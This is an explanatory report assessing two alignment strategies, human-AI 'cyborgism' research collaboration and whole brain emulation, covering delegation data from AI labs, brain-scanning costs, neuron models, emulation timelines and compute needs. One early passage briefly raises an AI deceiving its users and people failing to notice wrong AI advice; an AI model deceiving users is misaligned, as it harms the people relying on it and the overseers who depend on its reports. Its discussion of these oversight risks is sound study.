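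*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports even more encouraging results. People scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher with an AI than alone, even when the model did worse than the typical person. They improved even on questions the AI couldn't answer by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers. Skill at working with AI was only moderately related to skill at working alone, which fits Kees and Janus's belief that researchers should train to work with AI. The paper calls the gains in scores "synergy", but they are gains compared with the person working alone, not with whichever of the two did better alone.

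A second dataset in the same paper is less reassuring. When the AI simply gave advice, people gained nothing on the questions where it was wrong, which are the cases that should most worry an alignment researcher. Losing a few points of accuracy might be worthwhile if the person involved would notice an AI deceiving its users, but not if they notice very little.

Feedback seems to help human–AI pairs. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 analysis and found that pairs tended to do better when people learned afterwards whether they had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also got this feedback and with losses when they didn't, presumably because an explanation can also persuade people of a wrong answer.

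That is awkward for alignment research, which Kees and Janus themselves describe as wordy, philosophical and often out of touch with reality, in contrast to the trial and error of ordinary AI development. A researcher who uses a model to think about how a future superintelligence might behave may wait years to learn whether an idea was any good, while people building more capable models often find out within days.

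### How long will the human part stay useful?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gave figures for work that OpenAI's researchers hand over to AI agents. The figures show how quickly this kind of delegation is improving, but they aren't evidence that cyborgism works, because delegation is the alternative that Kees and Janus opposed.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed, without anyone stepping in, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

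If the odds of success kept growing at the same rate, agents would complete about 71% of the shorter tasks by May 2027, and about 87% of both the shorter and longer tasks by around the end of that year. Seven months of data with a changing mix of tasks can't support a real forecast, but planning on people being needed for this kind of work in 2028 would be rash.

Performance also varies a lot around the average. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models. People still choose the tasks. The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgment, and they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. GPT-6 Astra is one of the company's main models. For its successor,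 GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

None of this measures how much faster research goes. OpenAI's researchers each ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day on average, but more machine hours need not mean more science, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* argued about an earlier figure of 3.1. In the report that gave the earlier figure, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The best outside estimate comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on clearly defined tasks (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the change. That wasn't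 a controlled experiment, and there doesn't appear to be one for research.

As agents get faster, people become the bottleneck. If people have to do a share h of the work at their own pace, the whole project can speed up by at most a factor of 1/h, however fast the machines are. Leaving a fifth of the work to people therefore limits the speedup to a factor of five. Loom is an extreme case, because somebody has to read every branch. A laboratory in a race will be tempted to remove people from the work, first where they add least and later wherever their contribution is worth less than the time lost waiting for them.

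People are still useful. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, they set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Even if AI becomes better than people at this too, someone could reasonably want a human to decide what an AI should value. That is a reason to keep people in charge, but it has little bearing on whether interleaving their thoughts with a model's is a good way to do research.

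### Can it speed up every other route?

The workshop's participants didn't expect cyborgism to have much effect on alignment even if it succeeded. A commenter on *Distillation* replied that it should instead be judged as a "meta-agenda", a way to speed up all other research, including research on neurotechnology. It might therefore be better to build good AI tools first and use them to develop brain interfaces later. Companies could sell the tools, which would pay for rapid development. Progress would also be easy to measure, for example by asking researchers how much a tool had sped up their work.

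The first part of this has held up well. AI tools now help with nearly every kind of research, and the commenter was right that the workshop's definition grouped very different things together. But the argument succeeds partly because its definition of cyborgism is so broad that any use of AI counts. It supports building good software, but gives almost no reason to implant anything in a researcher's head.

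The proposed measurement relies on surveys, which makes it weaker than it sounds. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date and today's may well save time, but people can still misjudge the effect. It would be simple enough to time them instead.

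Selling the tools creates a bigger problem, because AI developers can buy them too. Kees and Janus considered this the weakest point of their plan. They suggested avoiding public demonstrations and tools that work out of the box, and keeping the most powerful tools secret if necessary. They also recognised that these precautions would be harder to maintain as the tools improved. The commenter's commercial version abandons them. AI developers also get faster feedback than alignment researchers, so they could easily gain more from the same product.

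Even private use has this problem to some extent. Each time someone using Loom picks one continuation over four others, they produce the same kind of data that RLHF uses to train a reward model. Kees and Janus warned that it would be tempting to collect these choices and automate them. A researcher who spent a year steering a model towards good ideas would have recorded thousands of choices that could be used to train a model to do the steering instead.

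Deference is harder to guard against, because people may not notice it in themselves. One precaution is to decide when people and AI must reach their judgments independently before comparing them, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists among the choices a research team should make. That suits a team that delegates work to AI, but cyborgism mixes human and AI thinking from the start, so there may be no independent human judgment left to compare. Janus mentions a running joke that whenever a collaborator suggested an idea, GPT-3 had already suggested it. That could mean the model produced many good ideas, or that two people had spent so long with it that they had started to think alike.

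## What would it take to emulate a human brain?

Emulating a human brain would take a scan of the whole brain fine enough to show every synapse, and an accurate account of how neurons respond to signals and change as a person learns. Nobody has either. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of several worms and two fruit flies, but no one has built a convincing emulation of any animal. Max Schons, a physician who led a review of the field in 2025, gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human emulation, but thinks it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer.

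### What counts as an emulation

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom distinguished simulation from emulation in a 2008 roadmap, when brain emulation was largely theoretical. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs. An emulation also reproduces their internal causes, at some chosen level of detail.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or find that there wasn't one. In Donoso's terms, the diary is a small sample of behaviour A, and many different brains could have produced the same diary.

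The "chosen level of detail" can vary widely. The web version of the review, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, requires at minimum that a model cover nearly all neurons, follow an accurate connectome, include a variety of cell types, and have fine enough time resolution to represent spikes. It doesn't require learning, so a model could qualify without being able to remember anything new. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which includes wiring that changes with activity as well as some non-neuronal cells and hormones. The stricter standard is better for alignment, because an emulated researcher who couldn't learn would make little progress.

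Schons expects the first emulations to be of a generic human brain rather than a particular person, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. But the workshop's idea of uploading a team of alignment researchers requires particular people with their knowledge and values intact. It's unclear what a generic brain would know or care about, or whether a brain made by averaging the wiring of several people could think.

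Combining data from different people's brains is safer for working out how neurons behave than for working out how they are connected. Neurons of the same type probably behave in much the same way in different people, while most of what a person has learned is in the connections of their own brain. An emulation of a particular person would therefore need a complete scan of that person's brain, but many of its rules for how neurons behave could come from experiments on other brains.

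### Scanning the structure

A scan has five stages.

1. **Preservation.** Technicians treat the brain with chemicals that fix its structure in place. Everything after this destroys the tissue, so the person has to be dead, and a failed scan can't be repeated.
2. **Slicing or expansion.** For electron microscopy, a machine cuts the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick. The alternative is to soak it in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, which swells the tissue to as much as 20 times its original width.
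3. **Imaging.** The finest nerve fibres are only tens of nanometres across, so each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) has to be about 10 to 20 nanometres wide. Electron microscopes can do this directly. Light microscopes resolve about 200 nanometres, which becomes 10 if the tissue is 20 times as wide.
4. **Tracing.** Software lines up the images and follows each neuron from one to the next.
5. **Proofreading.** People correct the places where the software has split one neuron into pieces or merged two neurons into one.

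Expanded tissue can also reveal more of a synapse's chemistry than electron microscope images, which mainly show its shape. Technicians can stain the tissue with dyes that mark particular proteins, including the receptors that help determine what a synapse does.

The cost of the imaging is easy to estimate roughly. Twenty electron microscopes running for four years could image a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres, which makes 80 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times as large, so it would need

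80 × 2,400 ≈ 190,000 microscope-years.

Prices vary widely, but if each microscope costs $1 million, needs another $1 million in maintenance and lasts four years, the project would wear out about 48,000 of them, at a cost of nearly $100 billion.

Expansion looks worse with a standard laboratory microscope. One of the most advanced methods uses one to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, or about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. At that rate, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Faster microscopes collect voxels 56 times as quickly, so using them with this method would reduce the total to about 16,000 microscope-years. 16,000 microscopes would finish in a year and cost $4 billion at $250,000 each.

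| Method | Microscope-years for a human brain | Rough cost of the microscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | $100 billion |
| Expansion, standard microscope | 900,000 | Not estimated |
| Expansion, optimised | 16,000 | $4 billion |

Nobody has built what the last row describes. The faster microscopes don't yet have the resolution to trace every neuron, and each extra round of staining would add time and cost. These figures exclude laboratory staff, tracing and storage. Storage alone is a serious problem, because a human brain contains about 10^21 voxels of 10 nanometres, which would fill a zettabyte at one byte each. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), puts the world's storage capacity at tens to hundreds of zettabytes. Compression would greatly reduce the space needed.

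### The proofreading problem

Until recently, imaging was a small part of the cost of mapping a brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading the resulting map would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

Proofreading one fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, according to Schons. At that rate, proofreading the about 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain would take roughly 29 years of full-time work, close to the 33 person-years that the first complete fly connectome took. A mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more because it is much larger and has more branches. If human neurons took 40 hours each, proofreading all 86 billion would take about 1.7 billion person-years.

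Software will have to do nearly all of this. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, reduces human proofreading about 80-fold by learning what real neurons look like and rejecting implausible connections. Even with that reduction, a human brain would still require more than 20 million person-years of proofreading. The non-profit E11 Bio is trying to make tracing easier. It gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which show up under the microscope as a distinctive colour, so that software can recognise two distant fragments as parts of the same cell.

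To map a whole human brain for about a billion dollars, researchers would have to get the full price down to one cent per neuron. Mapping the first worm cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent projects on small animals have cost about $100. That is a fall by a factor of about 165 in four decades, achieved partly on animals with simple neurons. For mice, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron, so the full price would have to fall from there by a factor of at least 100,000.

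Schons thinks automation will largely solve proofreading in the next few years. If it does, a first mouse connectome would cost a few hundred million dollars, and multiplying by about a thousand gives roughly $100 billion for a first human one. Many people in the field share this confidence, and recent progress makes it reasonable.

### How a neuron responds

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but an emulation also needs rules for what they do with the signals. Over milliseconds, these rules are fairly well understood. The simplest useful version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

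τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + input.

V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage, and τ sets how quickly it leaks back to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and V returns to its starting value. Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, and a steady input would eventually raise the voltage by 10 millivolts. The neuron then fires after about 24 milliseconds.

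Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of a whole fly brain this way in 2024. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that they gave every neuron the same τ, threshold and other properties. When neuron j fires, neuron i receives an input of c × A, where A is the number of synapses from j to i, with a minus sign if j inhibits other neurons. The constant c is the same for the whole brain, and the researchers found its value by trial and error.

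This works surprisingly well. When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the wiring to the feeding neurons, in patterns that roughly matched recordings from real flies. Another group modelled the fly's visual system by combining its wiring with the task of detecting motion. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, that model accurately predicted which neurons respond to different things living flies see.

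However, as Mineault points out, counting synapses doesn't give the exact strength of a synapse, the delay before a signal arrives, or the electrical properties of each neuron. More detailed models divide every neuron into compartments and represent the channels that let charged particles through its membrane. A neuron in such a model can easily have 50,000 adjustable numbers, and somebody has to measure or infer them.

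The clearest evidence that wiring isn't enough comes from the worm *C. elegans*. Randi and colleagues used light to activate individual neurons in living worms and measured how the other neurons responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't go where one would expect from the connectome. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to unconnected cells. Researchers have found 461 pairings of such chemicals with their receptors in the worm, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes them.

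### How a neuron changes

The harder rules concern learning. Neurons change over several timescales, and the slower changes are less well understood.

| Timescale | What changes | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltage and spikes | Well-tested equations |
| Up to several seconds | Synapses briefly strengthen or tire | Reasonable models |
| Minutes to hours | Synapses strengthen or weaken lastingly | Models fitted to laboratory experiments |
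| Days to weeks | Synapses form and disappear | Poorly understood |

A typical learning rule depends on timing. If the sending neuron fires Δt milliseconds before the receiving one, the synapse between them strengthens by

Δw = a · e^(−Δt/T),

where a and T are constants, and if they fire in the opposite order it weakens. Rules like this reproduce what happens when experimenters stimulate neurons in a set pattern. Nobody knows whether they hold for the irregular activity of a brain going about its day. They also have no place for sleep, stress, hormones or the making of new proteins, all of which affect what people remember.

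Methods with enough resolution to map every synapse destroy the tissue, so they provide only one snapshot per brain. Researchers can't use them to watch individual synapses over several days while an animal learns. They could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate each in a known way, and examine it at a known time. At $50 to $100 per neuron, a million such measurements would cost $50 million to $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. It isn't clear how many measurements they would need, or whether neurons in a dish learn as they do in a living brain.

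Most current models avoid the problem by keeping their synapses fixed. Such a model could hold a thought while the relevant neurons kept firing, which might be long enough to answer a question, but it would then lose the thought because nothing in the model had changed to store it. People with severe amnesia can talk sensibly and forget the conversation minutes later, but they can still learn skills, and their synapses keep adjusting in ways that help stop activity from dying out or running away. A model with fixed synapses would lack both, so it would probably behave plausibly for seconds or minutes at most.

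Getting the learning rules slightly wrong might be worse in some ways than leaving them out, because the errors would build up. As a rough comparison, some sedatives impair the formation of new memories and some antidepressants change people's emotional responses, though both leave the brain's wiring as it was. A slightly inaccurate emulation could resemble the original person at first and then drift away, as if permanently on such a drug.

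### From worm to human

Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed progress in five species. The table combines their findings with figures from the two accounts Schons wrote for general readers.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once | What the best models do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About ten individuals | About 50% | Crawl towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Scanned, with proofreading under way | 70–80% | Hold position in a current |
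| Fruit fly | 140,000 | One female brain, one male nervous system | About 1% | Feed and groom |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, partly proofread | 1–2% | Reproduce activity in a patch of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, with 104 neurons proofread | Almost none | Run simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

Sceptics of brain emulation usually point to the worm. Its wiring has been public since 1986, but there is still no convincing digital version. The best model, BAAIWorm, includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons and reproduces its zigzag path as it crawls towards food, but not much else. Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record because it twists into coils and swings its head nearly twice its own width every second, so microscopes lose track of its neurons. This is a fair explanation for the delay, but Schons still concedes the sceptics' main point that a wiring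 diagram doesn't produce a working animal by itself.

The larval zebrafish may be the best animal to watch, because it is transparent and has a vertebrate's brain. In a project lasting several years, researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one fish as it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, then scanned the same fish with an electron microscope to map its wiring. Once the map, or connectome, is finished, they can test directly how well wiring predicts activity. They expected to finish it in 2026, but it doesn't appear to be out yet. The activity recordings took about one image a second, which is far too slow to catch individual spikes.

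The leading mouse dataset covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or 0.2% of the brain. The US National Institutes of Health is funding work to scan about 3% of a mouse brain by 2028. Earlier projects were much more ambitious. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union later put about €1 billion into the related Human Brain Project. The two projects produced useful tools and partial models, the largest of which covered less than 10% of a rat's brain.

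In 2024 Jianfeng Feng's group at Fudan University in China ran a human-sized simulation of 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, taking ten hours to cover five minutes of brain time. The researchers inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of Feng's own brain and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The model's predicted brain scans correlated moderately with Feng's. But an MRI scan can't show individual synapses, so the model contains none of Feng's memories and isn't an emulation of him in any useful sense. It mainly shows that computers can simulate that many neurons, though slowly.

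### The virtual flies of 2026

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to clean its antennae, and eating. The Decoder reported the company's claim in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, and social media posts soon described the fly as an upload.

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds.

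1. Events in the virtual world activate matching sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. Activity spreads through Shiu and colleagues' model of the brain.
3. The software reads a small number of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. One type indicates forward speed, two indicate turning, and others indicate grooming or feeding.
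4. Separate programs, already trained to imitate real flies, turn those commands into leg movements. The fly's new position then determines what it senses next.

So the brain model determines roughly when the fly turns, grooms or eats, while other software controls how it walks. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons. Eon's team used only a few and set by hand how strongly each one affects the body. They also call the simulated fly's vision somewhat "decorative", because it barely affects what the fly does. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

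Even the decision to walk may not have come from the simulated senses. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* reports an attempt to replicate the demonstration and finds that the fly seemed to move forward because the software directly stimulated one type of neuron, not because it had tasted sugar.

The demonstration showed that researchers can connect a whole-brain wiring model to a body and get recognisable behaviour from it, which is a real step. The model still falls short of the minimum standard in the web version of the review, because its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* asks the field to agree on definitions and tests of success before anyone claims an upload. Shiu worked on the virtual fly, co-wrote the 2025 review and holds shares in Eon, so the group setting the standards partly overlaps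 with the group trying to meet them.

A more important advance came on 3 September, when Google Research, the Janelia research campus and their partners published the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date, and HHMI Janelia counts more than 166,000 neurons in it. Unlike the map that Eon used, it includes the nerve cord, which carries commands from the brain to the legs and wings. Researchers could use the new map to replace much of the hand-made link between brain and body.

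Within days, people had posted videos of the new connectome playing computer games. Mineault examined the projects with public code and found that most didn't run a full loop from the senses to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber, a game of hitting blocks in time to music, had trained on a single song, couldn't play others and hardly used its eyes. In some other projects, a flexible program on top of the connectome did the learning, so the fly's wiring didn't matter.

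### Why data is the bottleneck

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a shortage of biological data limits brain models more fundamentally than computing power does. For example, a 1980s computer chip could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as a worm has, but nobody knew what numbers to put into the equations for the worm's neurons.

Simeon and colleagues' work on the worm, which has only about 300 neurons, gives an idea of how much data emulation might need. They trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next, and the predictions held up for roughly 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. Doubling the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. Extending the predictions to 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from around 8,400 worms. These networks didn't use the worm's wiring, and a model that did might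 need far fewer recordings.

More recordings of the same kind may not be enough, because a model can produce the same activity with different settings. To tell which settings are right, researchers have to switch neurons on or off and observe the effects. They also need data on wiring and activity from the same animal, and very few such datasets exist.

In humans, structural scans and recordings of brain activity are likely to improve at very different speeds. Technicians can spend years slicing and scanning a preserved brain, but they can only record activity in a living one. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce 17 trillion measurements per second. The best optical recordings in mice cover a million neurons about 20 times a second, which produces about 20 million measurements per second.

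Zanichelli and colleagues therefore suggest starting with small animals in which researchers can measure nearly everything. Researchers would learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, then use the same method on a scanned human brain. Schons thinks this is promising but speculative.

The main doubt is whether what works in a fly will work in a person. Mineault notes that wiring varies little from one fly to the next and largely determines what the circuits do, whereas learning plays a much bigger part in the mammalian cortex. A model that ignores learning can therefore get further with a fly than it could with a human, and we would learn little from success with flies about the rules that matter most for a person's memories and values. Testing the approach on mice would be much more informative.

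### Schons's dates

In 2026 Schons offered dates and budgets for each step, based on conversations with experts and on trends in the technology.

| Emulation | Date | Cost | If things go badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or larval zebrafish | 2029 to 2034 | About $100 million | Not given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten times the cost, ten years later |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

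The mouse and human dates each assume that the previous step has succeeded, and Schons describes them as optimistic. All of the stated uncertainty is toward later dates and higher costs, so the late 2040s is closer to the earliest plausible date than to a best guess. The human budget also seems low compared with Schons's own figure of about $100 billion for the first human connectome. It makes sense only if scanning becomes much cheaper in the meantime, which the optimised expansion method might allow.

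These dates also depend on funding that the field doesn't yet have. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and the first aligned recording and scan of a zebrafish cost more than $10 million and took several years.

Schons doubts that AI will shorten the schedule as much as people might expect. AI has already transformed tracing and could do the same for modelling. But tissue takes time to preserve, stain and expand, cultured neurons take months to mature, and experiments on learning last as long as the learning does. Mistakes in these steps can also go unnoticed until the end. If researchers discovered after scanning a human brain that they should have stained for one more protein, they would need another brain.

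## Would emulated people arrive in time, and would they help?

Emulated people will probably arrive too late to help with the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. Even with an AGI's help, building the first emulation would probably take a year or more, and running it would cost far more than employing a living researcher. Emulation looks much better as a route if governments stop AI development for a long time.

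### Two reasons to copy a person

*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* claims that an emulation would keep human values, so nobody would have to teach them to a machine, and that a team of emulated researchers could solve alignment, especially if they thought faster than living ones. The organiser of *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue from November 2023, saw emulation as a third option besides slowing AI down and making alignment researchers more productive.

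One faithful copy of a decent person is enough for the first benefit, but the second requires many copies, running quickly, at a price somebody will pay.

In May 2023 thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire to discuss whether they could speed up emulation. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) gives three conditions for the strategy to work: AGI must not arrive extremely soon, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly, and that effort must not create new risks or ethical problems. Some participants were very optimistic. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain preservation company, discussed uploading a human brain within five years. That would be 2028, about two decades before Schons's current optimistic date.

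### Dalrymple's plan

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, presented a more detailed plan at the same workshop. He thought it might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. The plan goes roughly as follows.

1. Grow organoids, small lumps of human neurons thin enough to see through, and film their activity.
2. Preserve and expand the same organoids, and label the proteins in the neurons' membranes so that a microscope can tell them apart.
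3. Train an AI to predict the filmed activity from the microscope images.
4. Check the predictions on slices of human brain.
5. Scan a whole preserved brain the same way, and have the AI supply the numbers that a simulation needs.

Dalrymple concentrates on membranes because people react in a fraction of a second. In that time chemicals can diffuse only across the gap between two neurons, so the rest of the signalling must be electrical, and voltage differences exist only across membranes. Dalrymple guessed that the membranes contain at least dozens of importantly different proteins, and gave about a 70% chance that they would hold up the project. Scanning alone would take some 600,000 microscopes and $120 billion. X-rays from particle accelerators might reduce that to $3 billion, but they can distinguish very few proteins.

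Tsvi Benson-Tilsen objected that this argument covers three-second reactions, while most of the thinking people care about takes more than five minutes. Longer thinking may depend on slower changes in the brain, which the argument leaves out. Dalrymple largely conceded the point, saying that uploads made by any known process would probably be unable to learn or form memories. They might still be useful if researchers can split hard problems into pieces that each need only a little thought, but Dalrymple was very unsure about that. Dalrymple also doubted that uploads would save the world even if their memories worked, which is partly why Dalrymple no longer works on uploading.

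The dialogue's organiser guessed that an upload of a mathematics olympiad medallist, made just before the exam and unable to form new memories, would do about as well as the original. One commenter replied that the medallist's skill came from months of study. A copied expert might still be far better in its own field than GPT-4, then the leading language model, but it wouldn't be much use if it couldn't master anything new. GPT-4 couldn't solve olympiad problems, but later models reached gold-medal standard in 2025, so the copy would no longer have that advantage.

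Another participant in the dialogue worried that when a simulation disagreed with the living tissue, the fault could lie in the software, the scan, the recordings, or some biological process that nobody had thought to measure. Researchers could easily adjust the simulation until it fitted and never find the real error. Byrnes's *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), a reply published the next day, gives reasons to doubt that people can upload a brain without first understanding how it works.

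### If AGI arrived tomorrow

Schons's optimistic date for emulating a generic brain is the late 2040s, and that emulation might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. At the Oxfordshire workshop, Lisa Thiergart expected dangerous AI within about five years. Even if dangerous AI arrives much later than that, the two timelines overlap little.

An AGI could do the tracing and programming and choose better experiments, but it would still have to wait for living cells to grow. The times below are rough guesses for a project with an AGI's help.

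| Step | What takes the time | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons change | Each batch of cultured neurons needs one to three months to mature, and the project needs at least two batches | 3–12 |
| Test the method on a mouse | Scanning a brain, running the emulation and comparing its behaviour with a real mouse's | 2–4 |
| Scan a human brain | Weeks of chemical preparation, then imaging and reconstruction | 2–4 |
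| Total | | 7–20 |

The steps mostly have to happen in order, because a mouse emulation is useless without rules for its neurons, and nobody should destroy a human brain before the method works on mice. The seven-month timeline assumes that everything works the first time, computer simulations of molecules replace most of the experiments, and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment. A careful project would probably also test the method on monkeys. It would then have to run an emulated person for months to check that they stay sane.

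A year would be remarkably quick for such a project, but the AI systems doing the work could improve a great deal in that time. The decisions the emulated researchers were supposed to help with might be made before the emulations were running.

Funding the field now would probably not help much with this. Suppose AGI is five years away, the field would otherwise spend $250 million by then, and all its work would save the AGI one month. An extra $100 million would be about 30% of the total, so it would account for about nine days of that month. If AGI is ten years away, the field might save two months, but it would also spend more, and the extra money would again account for about nine days. These inputs are guesses, but the reasoning behind them is fairly strong, because an AGI would quickly redo most of people's work, and the slowest step is the one people know least about.

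### How many emulated people could run?

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly detailed emulation running at normal human speed needs 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can do about 6.7 × 10^13 of the kind of operation required, so one person would need

1.4 × 10^19 / 6.7 × 10^13 ≈ 209,000 chips.

The H100's advertised speed is much higher, but that speed applies to multiplying large grids of numbers, and a brain's connections are too sparse and irregular to simulate that way.

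Most of those operations are unnecessary, because the simulation updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, while neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second. Software could instead update a synapse only when a signal arrives. With that change and less precise arithmetic, about 5,000 chips could do the calculations, even if the simulation included lasting changes to synapses.

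Memory then becomes the limit, because the chips have to store the state of all 170 trillion synapses whether or not they are active. With learning included, that comes to roughly 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes). An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one person needs

3 × 10^15 / 8 × 10^10 = 37,500 chips at the low end, and 62,500 at the high end.

So 40,000 chips are just enough at the low end, but the estimates of 10,000 or 20,000 hold only if engineers can compress the state. 20,000 chips can hold 1.6 petabytes, or about nine bytes per synapse. Engineers might make the state fit by deleting the weakest synapses, but nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation would still work properly afterwards, let alone that a person's memories and character would survive.

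Projections based on the AI 2027 forecast put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. The table assumes that each chip costs $2 an hour.

| Chips per person | People on 1% of the world's chips | People on all of them | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | 4,000 | $20,000 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 2,000 | $40,000 |
| 40,000 | 10 | 1,000 | $80,000 |
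| 62,500 | 6 | 640 | $125,000 |

This is far from the future in Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, where a single upload becomes "a vast population of hyperfast thinkers". More chips will allow a larger population, but making each emulation faster is harder. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds per step. With 20,000 chips, each one handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds for the calculations alone, so it couldn't reach tenfold speed, which allows only 10 microseconds per step. Adding chips would shorten the calculations, but at a hundredfold speed each step would have to finish in one microsecond, which is about how long it takes to send a single message between chips.

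The speed limit weakens the plan for an emulated research team. One commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* thought a community of unenhanced alignment researchers could solve the problem in a hundred years. At five times human speed, that work would still take twenty years. Another commenter expected the same community to settle on a plausible wrong answer and get everyone killed.

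Cost is the other problem. If an emulation costs $40,000 an hour to run and works at five times human speed, an hour of the emulated person's work costs $8,000, about 40 times what a senior professional might charge. Jacob Cannell argued at the Oxfordshire workshop that emulation has to cost no more than AGI to be economically viable. It might get much cheaper. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith estimated that about 10^15 operations a second could match what a brain does, hundreds of times fewer than the simulation needs even after these savings. Developers could try to reach that figure by training a smaller network to imitate the emulation. But the result would be an AI trained to behave like a particular person, which gives up much of the reason for trusting an emulation.

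### Would a copy keep the person's values?

The strongest argument that emulated people would help is in the 2025 essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. Its author would not exploit their own emulation and doesn't expect it to turn against them, because both would still want to protect the same family and friends. The author is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, but thinks near-perfect alignment is possible for only some people.

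Copying does change any value that refers to oneself. The essay's author wants to personally spend ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, and a copy would want to do the same. Both can do mathematics without conflict, but they would conflict if both wanted to be married to the same spouse.

Extreme speed could also damage the copy. An emulation running 10,000 times faster than everybody else would experience a one-minute wait for a reply as about a week, and the essay's author accepts that such isolation could drive it mad. This isn't much of a concern at the speeds that seem feasible. The copy is more likely to drift slowly away from the original as their experiences diverge, and it would have to keep studying the original just to remember what the original wants. The author suspects that close alignment would usually weaken eventually.

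Self-modification is the most serious threat. An emulation that stays as it is will fall behind AI systems that keep improving. To keep up, it would have to change its own mind far more than any drug does, and then rely on the altered mind to judge whether its values had survived. The essay suggests that an emulation could safely write software tools it fully understands, but that tools alone would probably not be enough.

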